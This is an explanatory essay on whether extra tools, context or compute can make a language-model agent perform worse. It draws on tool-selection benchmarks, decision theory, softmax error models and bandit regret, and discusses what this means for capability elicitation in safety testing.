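# The free-disposal argument: can extra tools, context or compute make an AI agent do worse?

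## What the argument claims and where it is used

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as functions that search a mailbox or read a file. If an agent reliably answers questions about overdue accounts with 8 tools, could it do worse after its operator adds 120 more that the task doesn't need?

According to the *free-disposal argument*, a capable agent should never do worse with extra resources than without them. An agent that had 8 tools and is given 120 more can still do everything it did before. It can use any new tool that helps and ignore the rest, so its results should improve or stay the same. The same reasoning applies to anything else an operator might add, such as background documents, time to reason or further attempts at the task.

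Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They wrote tasks over synthetic accounting, email, file and calendar records, and kept each task fixed while increasing the number of tools in view from 8 to 128, always including the ones the task needed. The extra tools pointed to the wrong workspace, region or collection, and the model had instructions for recognising the right ones. As a check, they ran the extra tools 13,158 times, and no call returned a record.

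Across 21 models, the success rate fell by an average of 12.3 percentage points when the extra tools disappeared after the model's first working call to a needed tool, and by 17.5 points when they stayed visible throughout. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost nothing, while Z.ai's GLM-5.3 lost more than 50 points. Much of the average loss resulted from Xu and colleagues' tight limit on how much a model could write at once, so the 12.3-point figure is not a reliable estimate for other settings. Still, a loss of any size contradicts the argument as just stated.

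### How a language-model agent runs

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs a program around it to open a file or send a message. This program, the *scaffold*, builds the text that the model reads, runs the tool calls that the model writes, and decides the order of steps. Many engineers call it a harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffold" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from, and "harness" for the layer that calls the model and handles its tool calls. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms, which is simpler and causes no problems when discussing the whole program.

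Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and other agents follow much the same pattern. Applied to one of the tasks of Xu and colleagues, whether to escalate an overdue case, it goes like this:

1. The scaffold assembles a single text, the prompt. It contains general instructions, a description of every available tool, and the user's question about the case.
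2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a final answer or a tool call, for example a request to search the account records for the case.
3. If the model wrote a tool call, the scaffold executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the whole text again, now longer, and writes its next call or its answer. The cycle ends when the model stops calling tools.

A *tool schema* describes a tool's name, its purpose and the parameters it accepts. The *tool menu* is the set of schemas the model sees at a given moment. Bolin explains that the schemas in Codex come from Codex itself, OpenAI's API and servers the user has connected. A user can therefore make the menu much longer by connecting servers, without changing the model.

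Under the plain cycle above, a model can't leave extra tools unread the way a person can leave a toolbox unopened. The tools reach the model only as text in the prompt, and the scaffold supplies that text again at every step. The model therefore processes each tool's description, usually several times, even if it never calls the tool. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the schemas took up about 3,500 bytes with 8 tools and about 55,000 with 128.

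Two limits apply to all this text. Models process text in *tokens*, each roughly a word or part of one, and each model has a *context window*, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one pass. Bolin points out that the window covers input and output together, and that an agent might fill it by making hundreds of tool calls for one request. The *output limit* separately restricts how much the model can write in a single response. In Anthropic's interface, this is a hard limit that covers the model's reasoning as well as the reply the user sees, according to *Effort*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation. A model can therefore reach the limit while still reasoning, before it has called a tool or answered.

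*Reasoning effort* is a setting that influences how many tokens the model uses on a request. Anthropic offers five levels on its recent models, from "low" to "max". The setting affects tool calls as well as reasoning, and at lower effort the model makes fewer, terser calls. Anthropic describes effort as a behavioural signal, so a model on a low setting still reasons about a hard problem, but less than it would on a high one. Effort therefore differs from the output limit, which cuts the model off regardless of the effort level.

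A *configuration* is a model plus the tools, context, scaffold, reasoning effort and budgets an operator runs it with. Every score is for a whole configuration. Anthropic likewise says of its own testing that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the scaffold and the model working together. The free-disposal argument compares two configurations of the same model, where the richer one has everything in the poorer one and something more.

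### Free disposal in economics

The name comes from economics, where *free disposal* is the assumption that anyone can discard what they do not want at no cost. This roughly holds for surplus food. A household with more bread than it can eat can give the rest away or throw it out for next to nothing, so the extra bread can't leave it worse off, even if it does no good. An economist who assumes free disposal can therefore rank a larger bundle of goods at least as high as any smaller bundle inside it, without asking what the household wants the goods for.

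Electricity is a case where the assumption fails. Surplus power is hard to store, and on a sunny, windy day with low demand there may be more of it than anyone wants. The wholesale price then drops below zero, which means traders must pay someone to take the surplus (Ma, 2026, *Negative prices for electricity are getting more common in Europe*). Producers could stop generating, but many prefer to pay because switching a plant off and on again costs money and because some producers still earn subsidies or contract payments for what they generate (Gilliver, 2026, *Electricity prices are dropping below zero in Europe*).

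Negative electricity prices are not rare. The International Energy Agency's *Prices*, a survey of wholesale markets, reports that prices were negative in 8 to 9 per cent of hours in Germany, the Netherlands and Spain in the first half of 2025, up from 4 to 5 per cent in 2024. S&P Global's *Rise of negatively priced hours points to reshaping of Europe's power markets* (2026) covers five large European markets, including Britain's, and puts the first half of 2026 about 2 per cent above the record level of the first half of 2025. In such an hour, a producer with an extra megawatt-hour loses money on it because it has to pay to get rid of it, even though there is nothing wrong with the electricity itself.

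For an agent, disposing of a tool means not calling it, and disposing of a document means not acting on it. The agent's situation somewhat resembles the power plant's, because the model has to read the surplus before it can ignore it, the surplus takes up room in the context window, and the model must pick the right tool from 128 descriptions instead of 8. The free-disposal assumption probably looks harmless here because neither kind of disposal has an explicit price.

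An agent can also keep using something it has recognised as useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents with search tools kept querying a failing source after judging its results useless. Without outside help, they rarely stopped searching to answer, even after five such judgments.

### Why safety testers have a use for it

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, want to know the most a model could do for any user. A casual test can miss this, because a model often does better with a careful prompt or a suitable tool. Testers therefore use prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to get a model to show its full ability, a practice called *elicitation*. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as evaluating models at the upper limit of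 their abilities.

The difficulty is the number of configurations. If an operator can switch each of ten optional tools on or off, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tool menus. Five levels of reasoning effort and three scaffolds bring the total to 15,360 configurations, without varying the documents or budgets. The 120 extra tools in the opening example allow 2¹²⁰ menus, or about 10³⁶. The set of configurations also keeps growing after release. The AI Security Institute lists new tools, longer context windows and new agent frameworks from third parties among its reasons to test a system again.

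General theory does little to shorten the list. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has written that the science of evaluation is underdeveloped and that nobody yet understands how scaffolding, tool use and prompting will affect performance.

Free disposal would make most of this work unnecessary. One configuration *weakly dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task. If richer configurations always weakly dominated the poorer ones they contain, a tester could run only the configuration with every tool, the largest budgets and the highest effort. If the model failed at a dangerous task there, it would also fail in the rest of the 15,360 configurations, which have fewer tools, smaller budgets or lower effort.

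Testers who reason this way speak of upper limits and bounds rather than "free disposal", the economist's term. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines elicitation as a procedure that "upper bounds" the performance a model might achieve on a task in deployment. One version bounds what a human adversary could get out of the model by building scaffolds for it or training it further. The developer uses a strong adversary of its own in place of untrusted outsiders, and treats that adversary's results as the most the outsiders could achieve.

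Such a bound can fail in two ways. The first is that scaffolds and training methods may improve after the test. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses this problem and notes that a developer can hardly assemble an adversary to match everyone who does machine-learning research. The remedy is to forecast such improvements and repeat the tests as conditions change. The second is that a user with fewer tools or less context or compute than the tester had might get more out of the model. The free-disposal argument seems to rule this out without any testing. If the argument is wrong, a dangerous ability could appear in a simpler configuration than the one tested, and monitoring for more powerful scaffolds would not catch it.

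### Two claims in one sentence

The claim that "a capable agent can ignore what does not help it" can be read in two ways, and much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between the two.

On one reading, the sentence is about what is possible. A *policy* is any rule that determines what an agent writes next, given everything it has read so far. The *ceiling* of a configuration is the best expected score that any policy could reach in it. Adding tools should not lower the ceiling, because the best policy for the original configuration is still available. A proof has to state the conditions for this, such as that the additions do not use up a budget the old policy needed. When those conditions are met, the claim is close to a point of logic, and it holds however capable the actual model is.

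On the other reading, the sentence is a prediction that a particular model's actual score will be no lower with the additions. This does not follow from logic alone. A model's *shortfall* is the gap between its score and the ceiling, the best score anyone could get. If an addition increases the shortfall by more than it raises the ceiling, the model's score falls.

The results of Xu and colleagues show that one reading can hold while the other fails. GPT-6.1 Sol solved every baseline task with 8 tools and lost nothing when the number of tools grew to 128, so a policy with a perfect record was available with the larger set. GLM-5.3 had solved 93 per cent of the baseline tasks. Over the whole comparison, its success rate fell by 53.5 points when the extra tools disappeared after the first working call, and by 59.7 points when they stayed. GLM-5.3's entire loss was shortfall, because GPT-6.1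 Sol's record shows that the ceiling had not moved.

A tester needs the prediction about the actual score, because a test measures scores and nobody observes a ceiling directly. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent in the richest configuration, where the ceiling, unknown to the tester, is 90. In a plainer configuration with a ceiling of 70, the same model scores 55. The richer configuration does have the higher ceiling, as the argument claims, but a tester who took 40 per cent as the most the model could manage would be 15 points too low.

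The field's vocabulary makes the slip easy. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2 advises users to keep the "max" effort level mainly for measuring the model's ceiling. "Ceiling" here means the highest score the model will produce, which is a prediction about behaviour, and the advice is sound only if more effort does not make the model worse on the task. The same page describes the gains above the "high" level as uneven and dependent on the task, and recommends trying several levels on one's own tests before choosing one.

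## The proof and the six assumptions behind it

The claim about ceilings has a short proof. Let A and B be a poorer and a richer configuration of the same agent, such as the accounts agent with 8 tools and with 128. A task is a type of question, such as whether an overdue case needs escalating, and the records behind it vary from run to run. A policy's expected score is its average over those records and over any randomness in the tools' replies. If the records were fixed, a policy that happened to print the right answer would score 100 without reading anything, so every ceiling would be 100.

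V_A(π) is the expected score of a policy π in configuration A, and V_B(π) is its expected score in B. The proof's one premise is that for every policy π an agent could run in A, there is a policy π′ it could run in B with the same results, so that V_B(π′) = V_A(π). The rest of the proof takes three steps.

1. Let π\* be the best policy in A. Its score is A's ceiling.
2. By the premise, π\* has a counterpart in B that earns the same score.
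3. B's ceiling is the maximum over all the policies in B, and the counterpart is one of them. B's ceiling is therefore at least as high as A's.

These steps work for any task on which the premise holds, and they don't depend on what the extra resources are.

The proof relies mainly on the best policy for A having a counterpart in B. That policy is a rule for responding to prompts with 8 tool schemas, and such prompts never occur in B. Its counterpart must remove the 120 extra schemas from the prompt, then write what the original policy would have written. Removing the schemas is the free disposal, and the policy itself has to do it. In the proof, any rule counts as a policy, so the counterpart always exists. A real model can do the same only if its training happened to produce equivalent behaviour.

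### The same result for information

Extra documents give an agent information rather than new actions, and decision theory has a parallel theorem for that case. The statistician I. J. Good published it in a 1967 note, *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the derivation and traces earlier versions to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage.

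Good's decision maker has to choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Let P(Hᵢ) be her probability for hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if that hypothesis is true. She can choose now, or she can first make a costless observation with possible outcomes E₁, E₂ and so on. Choosing now is worth

maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

which is the expected utility of the best single act. Observing first is worth

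Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ,

because she can pick a different act after each outcome. For any hypothesis, the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so the value of choosing now is also equal to

maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

The last two expressions differ only in whether the maximum comes before or after the sum over outcomes. The sum of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, because the best act for each outcome does at least as well, given that outcome, as any act she fixed in advance. The two are equal when one act is best whatever the outcome.

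Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate the theorem with a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which earns $1 if the horse wins and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose the bettor thinks a win is 50 per cent likely, so the bet has an expected value of zero. A tipster offers a free forecast, and she thinks he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss. If a favourable tip would raise her estimate to 70 per cent and an unfavourable one would lower it to 30, she should listen and bet only if the tip is favourable. That plan has an expected value of 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = $0.20. If she had started at 80 per cent and the tip could only move her to 90 or 70, she would bet in either case, and the expected value would be $0.60 with or without the tip.

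The same idea underlies a way of ranking sources of information that the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman introduced. Under their definition, which the statistician David Blackwell reports in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), one experiment is more informative than a second if any risk (expected loss) attainable with the second is also attainable with the first, whatever the risk function. The simplest way to meet this standard is for the second experiment's results to be reproducible by deleting or scrambling part of the first's, which statisticians call *garbling*. Anyone with the first experiment's results can garble them and then apply the decision rule they would have used with the second's, just as the counterpart policy deletes 120 schemas and then acts as before.

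Blackwell proved the converse, that if one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, then garbling the first can produce the second. This limits how many configurations a tester can rank without running them. Suppose one configuration gives an agent the company's contracts and another gives it the invoices. Nobody could reconstruct either set from the other, so each is better for some tasks. The same goes for a scaffold that makes room for new documents by summarising old messages. The new prompt is longer and has more documents, but nobody could reconstruct the old prompt from it, so it isn't more informative in this sense.

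### When free information is not free to use

Good's theorem applies only to information that is free to obtain and use. Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" must mean it takes no money or time and requires giving up no other opportunities. Looking must also not affect the events that determine whether an act succeeds, and the agent must know in advance that she will update her beliefs correctly on whatever she sees.

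These conditions also matter for information the agent already has. According to Torsell, Good treated a person's existing evidence as a record, and consulting the record as another observation, which is worth making "provided that the cost is negligible". Graves (1989) reads the original result as the claim that a decision maker can't raise her expected utility by ignoring something she already knows. This version is closer to a language model's situation, since its documents are already in the prompt. Unlike Good's decision maker, though, a model under the plain agent cycle can't leave them unread when reading them would take too much effort.

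Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, put a price on reading. Their agent must guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1 from a series of signals, each of which is right more often than not. A correct guess earns 1, and every signal it reads costs a small amount. After some number of signals the next one is worth less than it costs, and the agent does better to disregard the rest. To put numbers on this, let each signal be right 70 per cent of the time and cost 0.03 to read, and let the agent go with the majority:

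| Signals read | Chance of a correct guess | Cost of reading | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.09 | 0.694 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.15 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 0.33 | 0.592 |

An agent that has to read all eleven signals ends up about 0.10 worse off than one that reads three, though every signal was honest and relevant. But a benchmark that counts only correct answers subtracts nothing for reading, and by that measure eleven signals are clearly best. On such a benchmark, reading lowers the score only if it uses up a budget the agent needed or makes its later work worse.

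Ahmed and Salow argue that free information can hurt even someone who updates and chooses exactly as Good requires. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, an observer can only narrow the direction down to three neighbouring ones, so if the hand points to 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so her evidence favours the wrong answer, and the same happens wherever the hand points. Suppose she can buy two bets at 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the direction is odd and the other paying $1 if it is even. Before looking, she values each at 50 cents and declines both. After looking, she values the wrong one at about 67 cents, buys it, and loses her 60 cents every time.

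Ahmed and Salow argue that the observer can't work out the true direction by taking the middle of her three, because she doesn't know exactly which three directions her evidence has left open. They accept that this account of perception is open to dispute, and claim only that Good's theorem is less of a platitude than it looks. Even if they are right about the clock, the dominance proof still holds, because the observer could have looked at the clock, declined both bets and lost nothing. She lost money because her way of responding to evidence led her to a different policy.

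### What the proof leaves open

Training fixes a language model's policy, which is a function from input text to output text, usually with some randomness in the output. The trained model doesn't choose the best policy from a set. The configuration is part of the function's input, so when an operator adds 120 tools, the input changes but the function stays the same.

The proof concerns only the best policies in A and B. It implies only that one model's scores in the two configurations can't be higher than the score of B's best policy.

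The best of all possible policies may be far beyond anything a computer could run, but using a more modest ceiling doesn't close this gap. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian point out that a perfectly rational agent can't exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. They propose *bounded optimality* instead: an agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program that its machine can run in its environment. The dominance proof still works with this lower ceiling, as long as the machine can remove the additions and run the old program within its limits. But a developer who trains a model gets a program that did well in training, which isn't guaranteed to be the best the machine could run. Its score can still fall short of the lower ceiling, and by different amounts in different configurations.

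That leaves the identity

score = ceiling − shortfall.

The score is the ceiling minus the shortfall, so an addition lowers the score exactly when it increases the shortfall by more than it raises the ceiling. For example, an operator might give the accounts agent a tool for reading scanned letters, which some cases need, in a package with dozens of search tools that look much like the ones the agent already has.

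| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 70 | 78 | +8 |
| Shortfall | 10 | 21 | +11 |
| Score | 60 | 57 | −3 |

The package makes 8 more cases in every hundred solvable, but the agent solves 3 fewer than before. If the shortfall had risen only to 15, the score would have gone up from 60 to 63, and the operator would have had no reason to suspect that the extra search tools had lowered it by 5 points. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that disposal was free.

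Adding something useless doesn't change the ceiling, so any growth in the shortfall is a loss. Xu and colleagues' design is a good test of free disposal because its extra tools never return a record. The identity is true by definition, so it can't explain why a shortfall grew.

The proof does put a limit on the damage. A model's score in A is at most A's ceiling, which is at most B's ceiling. The drop from A to B therefore can't be larger than the distance between B's ceiling and the model's score in B:

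score in A − score in B ≤ shortfall in B.

A model that scores within 2 points of the ceiling in the richer configuration can lose at most 2 points from the additions. The free-disposal argument is therefore nearly true of capable agents, if "capable" means scoring close to the ceiling in the richer configuration. A high score in the plainer configuration, the ordinary sense of "capable", isn't enough, as GLM-5.3's losses showed.

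The same inequality shows how much a single test in the richest configuration can rule out. Scores can't exceed 100, so a model that scores 95 there can score at most 5 points higher in any poorer configuration that the proof covers. A model that scores 40 could score up to 60 points higher. The test therefore rules out the least when the score is low, which is when a tester would like to conclude that the model lacks the ability.

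### The six assumptions

Using the proof to make a prediction about a real model requires six assumptions. Each comes with an example of how it can fail.

1. *Inclusion.* Everything that was possible before is still possible. A new scaffold that makes the agent call a planning tool before every answer breaks this, because the agent can no longer answer directly.
2. *Free presence.* A resource that the agent doesn't use takes nothing from any budget. This fails when the schemas of 120 unused tools fill so much of the context window that the account records no longer fit.
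3. *Inert presence.* An unused resource doesn't change how the agent does everything else. This fails when a long legal document in the prompt leads the model to answer in vague, cautious terms and leave out the figure the user asked for, even though the document has nothing to do with the case.
4. *Correct selection.* The agent uses an addition only where it helps. An agent that searches the wrong region's accounts with a new tool, finds nothing and reports that no payment is overdue has broken this assumption.
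5. *Costless planning and stopping.* Working out what to use and when to finish costs the agent nothing. This fails when the agent compares similar tools until it reaches its output limit, or finds the right answer and then keeps checking until it talks itself out of it.
6. *A fixed objective and an environment that does not react.* Success means the same thing in both configurations, and the same behaviour has the same consequences. This fails when a supplier learns that the agent now has permission to spend more and raises its price.

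A single addition can violate several of these assumptions at once. A large tool menu takes up space in the prompt, may distract the model from its instructions, and gives it more ways to choose wrongly. The assumption that the agent chooses correctly is particularly strong, since an agent that makes even occasional random errors can do worse when given options it should never take.

### Why planning and stopping cost something

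Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, use a game about prime numbers to show what goes wrong with assumption 5. A player sees a large odd number and must say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If she isn't charged for computation, the player should always work out the answer, however large the number. Once the work costs more than the extra dollar, she should decline. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had treated this kind of trade-off as a general problem for AI programs. They valued a computation by how much it should improve the decision, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses, and said an agent should stop when no further computation is worth doing. But deciding whether to keep thinking also takes thought, and Russell and Subramanian note that this decision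 is often harder than the original problem. Halpern and Pass leave this difficulty out of their model, where the players already know which program is best. The dominance proof has the same gap, because it takes the maximum over policies without counting the computation needed to find it. A real agent with 128 tools has to do some searching. In their work on decision theory, Halpern and Pass suggest that even starting to compare alternatives may take more effort when there are more of them, so that examining three options takes more effort if there are five in total than if there are only three.

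### When the environment reacts

Assumption 6 can fail even where disposal is free in the economist's sense. *A note on Gale's example* (Aumann and Peleg, 1974) gives the classic case of a trader who gains by throwing goods away. In the usual version, two traders with identical tastes exchange two goods. One starts with 20 units of the first good, and the other with 10 units of the second. At the price that clears the market, the first trader sells 16 units for only 2 of the other good and ends up with 4 and 2. If she destroys half her stock before the market opens, her good becomes scarcer and its price is eight times as high. She then sells 5 units for 5 and ends up with 5 and 5, which is more of both goods than if she had kept her full stock. Her larger stock hurt her because it lowered the price of her good. The example depends on both traders accepting the market price. If she could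 hold back stock to push the price up, she wouldn't need to destroy any. An agent may face the same difficulty in negotiations, auctions or games, where other parties respond to what it could do as well as to what it does. Most benchmarks don't have this problem because they use fixed records and a fixed scoring rule.

### Which reading needs which assumptions

As a claim about what is possible, the argument needs only inclusion, free presence and assumption 6. Together they establish the premise of the proof, that an agent could run every old policy in the new configuration with the same results. Inclusion means that the old actions are still available, free presence means that there is enough room left to carry them out, and assumption 6 means that they lead to the same outcomes and earn the same scores. The ceiling doesn't depend on whether a particular model gets distracted, picks the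 wrong tool or thinks for too long, because the best policy does none of these things.

The prediction about a real model's score depends on all six assumptions. The three assumptions behind the ceiling imply that the model would earn its old score if it behaved as it did before. Inert presence means that it does behave that way whenever it leaves the addition alone. Correct selection means that when it does use the addition, the result is at least as good on average. By assumption 5, making the choice doesn't itself lower the score, so the score can't fall.

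The six assumptions are sufficient for this conclusion, but one of them can fail without making the model do worse. Unused schemas do no harm if the context window has plenty of room, and a very useful tool can make up for many bad choices. A broken assumption only makes a loss possible, and the size of any loss has to be measured.

It also matters which assumption has failed, because the remedies differ. Inert presence, correct selection and costless planning depend largely on the model, so better training can bring an agent closer to meeting them. But if the account records no longer fit in the context window, or a scaffold has removed a direct route to the answer, even a perfect policy may do worse in the richer configuration. The operator would then have to change the configuration to recover the loss.

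## Why an agent that chooses with error can lose from useless options

Three simple models show how much an agent can lose when assumption 4, correct selection, fails. In each, the extra options are no better than what the agent already had, so any loss is shortfall.

### Picking a tool with some randomness

Suppose a task needs one particular tool, and the menu also has k distractor tools, which the task doesn't need. The agent scores every tool, and the right one scores higher than each distractor by an advantage d. The agent then picks at random, with chances proportional to the exponential of the scores, so it picks the right tool with probability

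e^d / (e^d + k).

| Advantage d | Distractors k | Right tool on one choice | Right tool four times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 95.5% | 83% |
| 5 | 127 | 53.9% | 8% |
| 10 | 7 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 127 | 99.4% | 98% |

With d = 5, the agent is 148 times as likely to pick the right tool as any given distractor, but with 127 distractors it still picks one of them almost half the time. With d = 10, the same menu does almost no harm. The two agents' accuracy on a single choice differs by less than 5 percentage points with 8 tools and by about 45 with 128, so a test on a short menu gives little warning of how an agent will do on a long one. Errors of this kind occur even on very short menus. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1 per cent of the time when always shown five tools, and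 93.1 per cent of the time when shown shorter lists fitted to each query.

The first agent would need an advantage of 7.9 instead of 5 to stay at 95.5 per cent with 127 distractors. Each time the number of distractors doubles, the advantage it needs rises by another 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.

Engineers call this formula *softmax*. Language models also use it in their attention mechanism, which sets how much each piece of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic requirement for attention, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weight on every item must shrink towards zero as the number of items grows. Attention weights are not tool choices, so neither result gives an agent's error rate. *Looking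 Is Not Picking* (2026) is closer to tool choice. It scores each tool by how likely the model is to start a call with that tool's name, then applies softmax to those scores.

An engineer can remove the randomness by always taking the option with the highest score, but that doesn't help if the scores are wrong. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), small networks learned to find the highest-priority item in sets of up to 16. Their scores contained small errors that did no harm at that size. In sets of 4,096, the gaps in priority between neighbouring items were smaller than the errors, and the networks found the right item only 36.3 per cent of the time, even when they read only the top-scoring item.

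### Choosing the option that looks best

In the second model, one option is worth 10 and k others are worth 8 each. The agent sees only an estimate of each value and takes the option with the highest estimate. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2.

| Inferior options k | Chance of choosing the best | Average true value of the choice | Average estimate of the choice |
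|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 9.52 | 10.40 |
| 7 | 38.5% | 8.77 | 11.33 |
| 127 | 7.0% | 8.14 | 13.25 |

With one inferior option, the average true value is 0.76 × 10 + 0.24 × 8 = 9.52. As k grows, error becomes nearly certain to give some inferior option the highest estimate, and the average approaches 8. It can't go lower, because the worst option is worth 8. The average loss therefore depends on both how many inferior options there are and how bad they are.

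The last two columns show that the agent expects more from its choice as the choice gets worse, so its confidence can't be used to detect the problem. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave its name to the gap between the winning estimate and the true value. A statistics blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision.

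When all the options are equally good, the agent overestimates the one it chooses but loses nothing by choosing it. The overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations with two options and 1.54 with ten, according to Smith and Winkler's figures as reproduced by Ben-Haim (2019) in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. If three options lie one standard deviation apart, the agent has a 73 per cent chance of choosing the best, and if they lie three standard deviations apart, the chance is 98 per cent. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected other figures in their paper but left these probabilities unchanged.

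Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which removes the over-optimism but doesn't recover the lost value here. If all the errors are equally large and the agent expects the same of every option in advance, the correction moves every estimate towards that expectation by the same proportion. The order of the estimates doesn't change, so the agent makes the same choice and still ends up with 8.14.

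If an agent in this model can't tell in advance which options are inferior, the best it can do is take the option with the highest estimate. An agent that knew which 126 options its operator had added could ignore them and keep its 9.52. The dominance proof assumes that the agent knows which options to discard.

### Finding out by trial which tools work

An agent may have to try its tools to learn which ones work, for example when their descriptions are vague or out of date. Mathematicians study this as the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The learner's *regret* is how much less it can expect to earn in total than if it had always chosen the best option.

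*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) proves that for every learning method, there is some problem with K options on which regret over T rounds is at least of the order of √(KT). Going from 8 options to 128 therefore makes worst-case regret about four times as large, though a method may do much better on most problems.

A second bound depends on the actual options. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) presents it as a sum with one term for each inferior option, so every useless tool adds to the bill. Suppose one tool works 90 per cent of the time and the others never work. Over 1,000 tasks, the bound comes to about three trials of each useless tool. The reason is that a tool as good as the best one would fail three times in a row only once in 1,000 attempts, so after three failures the agent can reasonably give up on it. Each wasted trial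 costs 0.9 of a success:

- with 7 useless tools, 7 × 3 × 0.9 ≈ 19 successes lost out of 900
- with 127 useless tools, 127 × 3 × 0.9 ≈ 343 successes lost out of 900

These figures are rough because the bound is exact only as the number of tasks grows without limit. The bound also applies only to agents that reliably learn which tool is best, whichever it is. An agent that stuck with the first tool that worked would waste fewer trials here, but would do badly where several tools work and one is much better than the rest. An agent that remembers nothing between tasks has to start the trials again each time.

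Additions that work as well as the best existing option have the opposite effect. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, show that if A of the K options are equally good and best, worst-case regret is of the order of

(K − A)/√(KA) × √T,

apart from logarithmic factors. If a is the share of options that are best, the first factor equals (1 − a)/√a, which doesn't depend on K at all. A menu of 128 tools with 16 equally good ones is thus no harder in this sense than a menu of 8 with one. The learner does need a rough idea of how many good options there are to get the full benefit.

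Language models don't learn by trial as efficiently as these methods. They often explore too little and settle on whatever has worked best so far, according to *When Greedy Wins* (2025). Options' names can also mislead them. In one of the three-option tests in *Semantic Bandits* (2026), the model Qwen3-32B had a normalised regret of 0.00 after nine turns when the names were helpful and 0.79 when they were misleading. Going from three options to five made no consistent difference to regret. That is weak evidence against the theory, since the √(KT) bound would rise by only about 30 per cent, but it suggests that misleading names can increase a model's regret more than a couple of extra options can.

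A chooser with too many options may also decide not to try any. Auster and Che (2025), in *Pandora's Box Reopened*, model someone who pays to inspect options, doesn't know how the rewards are distributed, and wants to keep her largest possible regret small. Adding options makes her less willing to start searching if the new ones cost at least as much to inspect as the cheapest old one. Each added option could be the only one with a prize, which gives her another way to search in the wrong place. Auster and Che note that a Bayesian chooser, who has definite probabilities for the rewards, could ignore the added options. The free-disposal argument is therefore safest for an agent that has reliable expectations about its tools before it tries them.

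### When a tool earns its place

Most tools help with some tasks, so the practical question is whether the help outweighs the errors they cause elsewhere. Suppose a tool adds g points to the score on a share f of tasks and costs t points on the rest. The average score changes by

f·g − (1 − f)·t,

so the tool pays only if f·g exceeds (1 − f)·t. Take the tool for reading scanned letters from the accounts example. If 2 per cent of cases need it, it adds 50 points on those and it costs 1.5 points on the others, the gain is 0.02 × 50 = 1 point and the loss is 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47. The average falls by about half a point, which a benchmark of a few hundred tasks would probably not detect. The tool would break even if 2.9 per cent of cases needed it. Free disposal is the special case where t is zero, and there any tool that ever helps is worth adding.

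*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) derives a similar rule for a single call: the agent should call a tool only if the gain in reliability exceeds the extra resources the call uses, suitably weighted. This rule doesn't determine whether the tool should be on the menu. An agent could follow it whenever it considered the scanner and still lose points if the longer menu made it choose wrongly more often among its other tools.

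The first model shows where t might come from, and why it is easy to underestimate. For the agent with d = 5, adding an eighth distractor lowers the chance of a correct choice by 0.6 percentage points, and the chance of four correct choices in a row by 2.1. Adding one to a menu that already has 127 lowers these chances by only 0.2 and 0.1 points. An operator who tested the large menu by removing one tool at a time would find every distractor nearly harmless, although removing 120 of them would raise the single-choice success rate by 41.6 points. *Eta Given Delta* (2026) defines a "marginal tool utility" for assembling the leanest set of tools for a task. On a crowded menu, an operator should measure such marginal effects for groups of tools as well as for single tools.

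### Similar tools and second chances

The models leave out two things that matter a great deal in practice. One is how similar the options are. The first model gives every distractor the same disadvantage, but a tool for current weather is much easier to confuse with a forecast tool than with a calendar. If distractor i trails the right tool by dᵢ, the chance of a correct choice becomes

1 / (1 + Σᵢ e^(−dᵢ)).

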